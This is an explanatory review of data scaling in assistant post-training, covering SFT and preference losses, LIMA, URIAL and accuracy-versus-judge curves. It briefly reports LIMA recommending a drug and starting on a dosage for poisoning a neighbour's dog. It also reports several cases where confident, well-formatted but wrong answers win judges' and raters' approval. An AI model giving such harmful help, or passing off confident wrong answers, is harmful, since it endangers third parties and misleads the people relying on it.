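# Returns to scale of demonstration and preference data in assistant training

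## How assistants are trained and how returns to data are measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant.

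Much post-training data consists of demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. A preference pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Both are expensive when people make them, and developers have used anything from about a thousand examples to millions. How much an assistant improves with more data matters for budgets and for a dispute about what post-training does. In 2023 some researchers claimed that a thousand careful demonstrations are enough. They based this on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and alignment mainly teaches style and format.

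### From base model to assistant

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on demonstrations. The model reads a prompt x, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that each token of the given response y becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response and log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users ask.

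A demonstration shows one good answer and carries no information about what would make another answer worse. Preference pairs supply that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which most later work adapted. After SFT, hired labelers ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The developers then trained a reward model on those rankings. A reward model is a language model with a changed final layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r, its score for the response. For each pair the loss is

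−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. For comparison, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

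In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the SFT model, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for text somewhat like the text it trained on. Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores, in which developers generate several responses, keep the best-scoring one, and train on it as if it were a demonstration.

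Reinforcement learning of this kind keeps several models running at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model and the generation of new responses during training. They began from a known result: under the penalised objective, the ideal assistant gives each response the probability that the starting model gave it, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the score through probabilities. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the assistant's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in the subtraction, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the assistant itself:

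−log σ( β·log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β·log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) ).

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p_ref the probability under the frozen starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to raise the chosen response's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the rejected one's. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1 requires the two log ratios to differ by 10. If that difference comes entirely from raising the probability of a 200-token chosen response, each token becomes about 5% more probable on average.

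Both preference losses have diminishing returns built in. A pair's effect on the training update is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model very little, and new pairs help most where it still gets the order wrong.

A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and only a correct answer earns a reward. Lambert describes several developers' recipes from 2026 that still start with SFT, then train separate specialist models with much more reinforcement learning and distil the specialists into one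 final model.

### What "amount of data" can mean

InstructGPT's datasets were small by later standards. The paper gives these sizes for the training sets:

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from OpenAI's customers | Total | What people added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | a written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
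| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | nothing |

The totals count prompts, and each prompt yields several preference pairs. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. "A million comparisons" can therefore describe the same labelling effort as "33,000 prompts". Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item.

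The SFT figure needs a similar adjustment. Labelers wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and the developers built more than one demonstration from each of these by varying which examples went into the prompt, so there were fewer distinct instructions than demonstrations. The developers also trained the model on the whole set 16 times, which makes about 200,000 presentations from under 13,000 demonstrations.

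More examples do not necessarily help if they are of a different kind. The InstructGPT team also fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter model on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model's responses to the SFT model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27% of the time.

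By 2024, different ways of counting training data gave increasingly different totals, because models were writing most of the responses. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gathered 23.3 million prompts and used 939,344 of them in SFT and 425,145 in preference training. Almost 22 million of the gathered prompts came from one mathematics collection, from which they kept 50,000 for SFT. They also repeated 24 prompts with handwritten answers to make 240 examples. The amount of human work behind the model, the number of distinct prompts used to train it, and the number of training examples therefore all differ, and the number of gathered prompts measures none of them.

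Examples also vary in length: a demonstration of step-by-step reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and a chat reply to a hundred. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that token totals hide the difference between many short examples and a few long ones. They are right, but their proposed formula uses the number of examples multiplied by the average length, which is the token total again. It is safest to report both the number of examples and their average length.

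The number of passes over the data, or epochs, also affects results. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameter updates at 51,200 and varied the number of passes, from one pass over 51,200 reasoning demonstrations to many passes over a few hundred. The resulting models scored very differently. Most experiments do not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. If every run makes three passes, the run with 10,000 examples processes a hundred times as much text as the run with 100, and some of its advantage may come from longer training rather than new examples.

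### The shape of the curve

Returns to scale here are the change in some measure of the assistant when the amount of data D grows by a given factor and everything else stays fixed. Researchers train a series of models on larger and larger subsets of the data, plot the measure against D, and fit a formula to the points. Either the plot or the formula is called a scaling curve.

Benchmark accuracy is often modelled as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the share of questions the model answers correctly, D is the number of training examples, and a larger b means a flatter curve. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fitted this form to several tasks and obtained a b of 4.97 for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics. With b rounded to 5, ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/5), or 1.58. A model that scores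 30% after 100 examples would then reach 47.5% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000.

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on whether they are measured per example or per tenfold increase in data. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 17.5 points, an average of about 1.9 per additional hundred examples. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 27.5 points, but an average of only about 0.3 per additional hundred. The curve therefore seems to level off on a linear horizontal axis but bends upwards on a logarithmic one, which most papers use.

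The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it passes 100% accuracy at about 41,000 examples and predicts 119% at 100,000. A power law in accuracy must break down somewhere below 100%, but the fit does not show where. The range of the data behind a fit therefore matters as much as the exponent. Raghavendra and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples for most tasks, and their mathematics set had only 7,500, so a fit to their data does not support any claim about a million examples.

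Loss has no ceiling of that kind. The usual formula is L = C·D^(−β) + E, where D is the amount of data, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and the first term is the loss that more data can still remove. (This β is unrelated to the constant in DPO.) In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) fitted this formula to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with D in tokens. For general instruction-following data they found C = 1.156, β = 0.051 and E = 1.097. The fit predicts a loss of 1.68 at 660,000 tokens, 1.62 at ten times as many, and 1.56 at a hundred times as many. Each tenfold increase removes 11% of the remaining loss above E. Removing half of it would take roughly 800,000 times the data, but an extrapolation that far is unreliable because the exponent is so small and the fit rests on five dataset sizes between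 220,000 and 2 million tokens.

Fits can also mislead when datasets are small. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters on subsets of 200 to 1,638,400 examples of translation, summarisation and mixed instructions. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply along the usual straight line. They attribute the slow start to the base model having already learned the equivalent of some task data, so the first few hundred examples add proportionally little. They represented this prior learning with a constant D_l, giving L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E, which reduced the average error of the fit from 0.036 to 0.007. A researcher who stopped at a thousand examples could mistake the slow early improvement for a plateau.

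A plateau is the part of a curve where more data no longer brings a measurable gain. Whether a gain is measurable depends on how much scores vary between runs on the same data. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT of their 70-billion-parameter model on identical data with three different random seeds, its average benchmark scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. With one run per dataset size, variation this large could hide a true gain of two points or produce a false one. Their 8-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.3 points over five seeds, so the smallest detectable gain differs from model to model. Lambert's rule of thumb, which is not read from any one curve, is that returns to SFT diminish sharply at around a million prompts.

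The choice of measure can also determine whether there is a plateau at all. InstructGPT's SFT models reached their lowest loss on held-out demonstrations after one pass through the training data. Further passes made the loss worse but kept improving the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. The developers made sixteen passes, a choice the ratings supported even though the loss favored stopping after the first.

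## Instruction tuning with about a thousand examples

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues from Meta and three universities tried to build an assistant from very little post-training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, using the ordinary SFT loss and no preference data. LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", is also the name of the resulting model.

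The experiment was meant to test what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when answering users. A subdistribution is, roughly, one kind of text among the many that a base model can produce. The base model could continue a question as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a helpful answer, and alignment makes it produce the helpful answer. They inferred that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. But the success of a small set would not prove the hypothesis, because a thousand examples might make a good chatbot even if further data would teach it new abilities. The hypothesis also leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and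 colleagues (2026) try to fix with a formal version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

### LIMA's data and training

The 1,000 demonstrations came from these sources:

| Source | Demonstrations | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
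| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens. By these averages wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the text.

Building the set took much more work than its size suggests. The team took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10, so forum users had already done part of the sorting by voting. The team discarded answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand and wrote 200 answers of their own in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

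Training ran for 15 passes in batches of 32, or about 470 parameter updates. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text predicted the quality of responses poorly, so the team looked at responses to 50 development prompts and hand-picked a saved copy of the model from between the fifth and tenth passes instead of using the final one. LIMA therefore relied on some human judgment that the count of 1,000 examples doesn't include.

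### How people rated the answers

The test set had 300 prompts, 230 written by a second group of the researchers and 70 taken from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with one from another system and chose the better, or neither if the difference was not significant. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's response was rated equal or better in 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The comparisons used these systems as they were in April 2023.

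Each of those systems had its own base model, so the percentages mix the effects of pretraining and post-training. One comparison held the base model fixed by also training LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 demonstrations of Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model. The workers preferred LIMA's responses more often than Alpaca's. That is good evidence that 1,000 careful demonstrations can beat 52,000 model-generated ones. It does not show how 52,000 careful ones would have done, because the two sets differ in authorship and style as well as in size.

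The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of these prompts, the training set contained an example in a related format. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, they added 13 more prompts to the remaining 7. Of these 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. The failure rate was 20% instead of 12%, but each response in a set of 20 moves the rate by five points, so the difference could be due to chance. The test may also have favored LIMA somewhat, because the people who wrote the training prompts had been in considerable contact with those who wrote the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' shared assumptions are visible in the data.

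The LIMA paper cautions that its model is less robust than commercial products. LIMA usually answers well, but an unlucky random draw during generation or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response. The human comparison used one response per prompt, so it could not have measured robustness. A model that answers well nine times in ten can look almost as good in such a test as one that never fails.

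### Quality, diversity and quantity in the ablations

Zhou and colleagues tried to find out why so few examples worked by running ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, usually on 2,000 demonstrations because training was less stable with 1,000. Each model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

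To test the effect of response quality, LIMA compared training on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. The filtered set gave a score half a point higher, which was statistically significant. But the filters selected for length and an impersonal style as well as for votes, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Under the grading instructions, a response also earned a 6 instead of a 5 largely for being well organised, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so some of the difference could be due to layout.

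To test the effect of prompt diversity, they compared filtered Stack Exchange data with the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The team concedes that this is weaker evidence than the quality result because the two websites differ in many ways. For example, wikiHow's responses are more than three times as long.

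People cite the quantity experiment as evidence of a plateau. The team repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data, up to a 16-fold increase, but the score did not improve. They concluded that returns depend on prompt diversity, with response quality kept high, and not on quantity alone.

The result supports the fairly narrow claim that, for a 7B model, more answers of one kind from one source did not raise the helpfulness scores GPT-3.5 gave it. Once the model has learned to write like a good Stack Exchange answer, ten thousand more such answers may improve it little, while a few examples of something else could still help. A grader that rewards complete, well-organised answers may also stop registering gains once the model has mastered the form, even if the model still gets facts or calculations wrong. On school mathematics, where correct answers can be counted, Raghavendra and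 colleagues' scores followed a power law up to 7,500 examples.

### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

A few new examples greatly improved LIMA's multi-turn conversations. None of its original 1,000 demonstrations had more than one exchange. In 10 live conversations, it often referred back sensibly to earlier messages, but in 6 of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Comparing whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in 7 and tied in 3.

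Zhou and colleagues take the jump as support for their hypothesis, arguing that 30 examples can hardly teach a model to converse and must have drawn out an ability it already had. That seems reasonable, though the test covered only ten conversations. The result also limits the claim that 1,000 examples are enough. Adding 3% more data of a missing kind helped more than a 16-fold increase in a familiar kind, so whether a small set is enough depends on whether it covers what users will ask for. Preliminary experiments with document structure also suggest that coverage matters. LIMA handled requests such as "summarise this in bullet points" poorly until the team added six examples with formatting constraints. It could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although no training example was a marketing plan.

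LIMA was less successful at refusing harmful requests. The training set included 13 prompts with toxic or malicious content, to which the researchers wrote full or partial refusals with explanations. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to refuse when the harm was obvious, as with a request for a celebrity's address, and to miss harm that was implied. When a user wanted to quiet a neighbor's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain the dosage.

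### Prompting without any training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* takes LIMA's argument furthest, with a result that uses no training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much alignment changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's tuned model, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens the models disagreed on were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The models also disagreed less as the answer went on.

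These percentages probably understate how much alignment changes the model. The base model was always given the tuned model's preceding text, and a good opening steers what follows. A few tokens can also change the whole answer, as when it begins with "I cannot" instead of "Sure".

If a good opening improves an answer so much, a prompt might supply one. The team's method, URIAL, places a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before each user's question. The text contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with example answers. One question is how to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer is a refusal with some advice. The other two answers address the question, go through numbered points and end with a summary. The base model then continues the pattern by answering the user's question. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a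 task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

On 1,000 test prompts, graded from 1 to 5 by OpenAI models, URIAL raised Llama-2-70B's score from 3.33 to 4.74, while Meta's tuned version scored 4.67. With Mistral-7B, URIAL scored 4.63 and the developer's tuned version scored 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7B reached 4.33 with URIAL, just short of the tuned model's 4.47. Going from three examples to eight barely changed the average score but raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97.

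URIAL still trailed OpenAI's models on coding, mathematics and scientific topics. The tuned open models trailed on these topics too, so some of the gap must come from their base models. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

The comparison with tuned models held up less well on other tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Some of their scores were:

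| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned model, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned model, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had originally tested. With newer models it scored much lower, especially on follow-up questions. Its examples are all single exchanges, and extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44 but barely helped a later version of Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's success depended a lot on its generation settings, which always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition.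 With those settings, the later Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using from 3 to 4,000 examples, though only the smaller sets fit in a prompt. The demonstrations came from SkillMix, a machine-generated dataset that combines many different skills. Prompting stopped improving between 10 and 30 examples. For Mistral-7B, fine-tuning matched prompting on the first turn up to about 50 examples and then kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompts. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions for both models. So a handful of examples can get a surprisingly good first answer from a base model, but the point at which more examples stop helping depends on whether they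 are used for prompting or fine-tuning.

Results from 2025 vary between model families. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated URIAL's own test in English. On Llama 3.1 8B, the URIAL prompt averaged 3.85 (without the safety score) against 4.62 for the tuned model, but on EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, the two nearly tied at 4.27 and 4.29. They suggest that preference training may explain the contrast, since the tuned Llama models had it and the EuroLLM ones did not. If they are right, a prompt can replace much of what demonstrations teach but less of what preference pairs add, though two model families are too few to settle that. The prompt also scored well below tuning on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at 2.70 against 4.20, and its scores fell in Spanish and French, while those of the tuned models held steady.

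Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fit this pattern less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the token comparison with a 32B reasoning model and a 1.5B base model. The differing tokens were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps". But disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response and then rose back to around 30%, instead of fading. Size alone does not explain this, because a 1.5B reasoning model from the same family agreed with the large one throughout. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

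### LIMA's data on newer base models

Other researchers have since trained newer base models on LIMA's demonstrations, with mostly disappointing results. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, compared them with a cleaned version of Alpaca and with 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, a mixture of many sources. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, using the ordinary SFT loss:

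| Base model | LIMA (1,000) | Alpaca, cleaned (52,000) | Tülu 2 (150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.57 | 28.29 | 28.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.15 | 48.85 | 47.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.44 | 42.08 | 44.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.31 | 53.24 | 63.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.48 | 52.54 | 54.11 |

LIMA's data came last on all five models, although it had beaten Alpaca's at 65B parameters in 2023. This is not quite a fair replication, because the models were far smaller than the original and some of the deficit may come from too little training. Chatterjee and colleagues made five passes over LIMA's data in batches of 64, which is only about 80 updates, while the Alpaca runs had about 1,600 and the Tülu runs about 2,300. LIMA's own team chose models that had gone through at least 150 updates.

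Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, compared datasets of equal size. They trained base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat. LIMA's examples gave no substantial advantage over 1,000 random ones from Alpaca or UltraChat, another machine-made set. This counts against the idea that careful curation made LIMA work, at least for models of this size. But the study gave some support to using small datasets, because on three of the base models, training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 from the same datasets brought no consistent gain in accuracy.

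The two sets of results seem to conflict because they come from different comparisons. Harada and colleagues added more examples of the same kind, as LIMA's quantity experiment had done, and found the same flat curve. Chatterjee and colleagues changed both the content and the amount of data, and the broad Tülu mixture did best on four of the five models. Together with LIMA's 30 dialogues, these results suggest that larger datasets help mainly when they add kinds of tasks that the smaller ones lack.

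## More demonstrations: judged chat quality and task accuracy

The flat curve in LIMA's quantity experiment came from a model's ratings of how helpful the answers were. Tests scored against correct answers often give a different curve. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on increasing fractions of three datasets. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, kept rising with more worked solutions. The MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 assigns, rose quickly up to about 1,500 chat conversations and only slowly after that, although the full set was 64 times as large. Coding scores rose steadily only in the largest model.

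Those curves differed in both training data and test, so either could explain why the chat curve was flat. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Infinity Instruct*. They trained Mistral-7B on 300,000 chat demonstrations, and in another run trained it on 3 million demonstrations of mathematics, coding and knowledge tasks before the same chat data. The extra 3 million raised the average score on six benchmarks from 43.9 to 52.0, but raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the responses with another model's, only from 23.8% to 25.5%. This comparison favors the benchmarks, however, because the researchers chose much of the mathematics and coding data to resemble the benchmarks' questions.

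### Accuracy on four kinds of task

Raghavendra and colleagues drew more detailed curves to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fine-tuned the base models Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset contained, always for three passes. Each model was trained for a single task. They trained the mathematics models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its test set. The coding models wrote short programs for HumanEval+. A third group answered multi-step questions, such as which government post an actress held, where the model must first identify the actress. They tested the last group on IFEval, which measures whether responses meet requirements that a program can check.

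All the results roughly followed P = a·D^(1/b), the power law described earlier with a constant a added. The fitted values of b imply these relative gains in score from ten times the data:

| Task | Training examples available | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-step questions | 2,700 | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 10% | 14% | 38% |
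| Instruction following, Conifer data | 5,000 | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following, Dolly data | 15,000 | 12% | 16% | 17% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 35% would raise a score from 40% to 54%. The fits share a formula, but the gains differ widely. On coding, the fit for Llama-3-8B rises only from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, which many developers would treat as a plateau. More examples helped more when they resembled the test. The two instruction-following rows both use IFEval, but Conifer's prompts contain explicit requirements like IFEval's, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions such as how to take up running. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) also found, across ten abilities and more than 500 saved models, that the effect of more data depends on the ability.

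The formula also fitted larger Llama models, up to 70 billion parameters, though the team could do fewer runs at that size. As the number of mathematics problems grows from 100 to 7,500, the fitted score rises from 34% to 62% for Llama-3-8B and from 53% to 86% for Llama-3-70B. The larger model gains more points, 33 against 28, but its score grows by a smaller proportion. The gap in points gained is much wider in the Llama 2 family, where the 7B model gains 11 and the 70B model 38. By contrast, *DS²-Instruct* (2026) trained Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on machine-generated questions and found that the gains shrank as the models grew.

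These curves have weaknesses. Each has at most five fine-tuned points, too few to tell a power law from a logarithmic curve. The multi-step test has only 100 questions, so a score near 36% has a standard error of about five points. Training also ran longer on the larger datasets, as in most such experiments, with about 150 parameter updates for 100 examples and 1,400 for 7,500.

The training sets were also narrow and closely matched to the tests, so the curves don't show what happens to a model's other abilities. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, the mathematics curve looked almost the same whether the mix contained all the chat data or 1/64 of it, so the rise does not depend on training for mathematics alone. But when they combined all three datasets at full size, the 7B model did worse on each ability than models trained on one dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues also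 checked whether GSM8K's test questions might have been in Llama 3's pretraining data, and found a similar curve on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems.

### Where accuracy and the judge disagree

To compare task training with chat training, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. They also had GPT-4o compare the two copies' responses, using the grading prompt from the LIMA paper. GPT-4o rated the LIMA-trained copy's response better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy's better 0.24% of the time.

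Correctness counted for little in these comparisons. If both measures used the same responses, these percentages imply that the LIMA-trained copy won with a wrong answer in at least 69% of comparisons and beat a correct answer with a wrong one in at least 16%. The likely reason is presentation. Each GSM8K demonstration is a short question followed by a calculation, ending with a row of hash marks and a number. A model that imitates these demonstrations solves more problems but doesn't write like an assistant.

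On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate copy. The task-trained copy answered 36% correctly and won 57% of comparisons, while the LIMA-trained copy answered 21% correctly and won 20%. The more accurate copy may also have sounded more like an assistant, because the demonstrations for this task begin by offering to go step by step and end in a full sentence. A higher win rate can therefore accompany higher accuracy on one task and lower accuracy on another.

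Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers of the Llama 3 base models and of versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full sets. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for format and reasoning errors, and checked mathematics answers for arithmetic errors too. Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Training might therefore look complete after 100 examples to someone who only glanced at the responses, because the responses already had the right format.

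The researchers add that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors (an r² of 0.98 for mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little evidence, because the correlation is based on a handful of models and GPT-4o looked for reasoning errors only in answers already known to be wrong, so the number of reasoning errors was bound to rise with the total. The separate counts for each type of error are better evidence, although they depend on GPT-4o's ability to find a mistake in a chain of reasoning.

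The team also tested whether post-training helps a model use facts it could not have learned in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended and wrote multi-step questions about them. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly, a version trained on LIMA's data 48%, and a version trained on older multi-step questions 71%. Chat training presumably helped by teaching the model to answer in the expected way, but practice on multi-step questions helped considerably more.

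### What raters reward

People can be misled in the same way as model judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. The amount of data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Larger base models raised the ratings. Adding imitation data hardly raised them, and accuracy on tests of knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell as data was added.

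Meanwhile the models' style kept moving towards ChatGPT's. The last column compares two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt:

| Measure of style | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
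| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The models needed more data to learn some parts of style than others. They had picked up the confident tone by 20 million tokens but were still learning when to use lists at 150 million. The confidence was often misplaced. In one example, a model explained a machine-learning method in a list, with an introduction and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. The responses also became less toxic as the imitation data grew, so some of what the models copied was useful.

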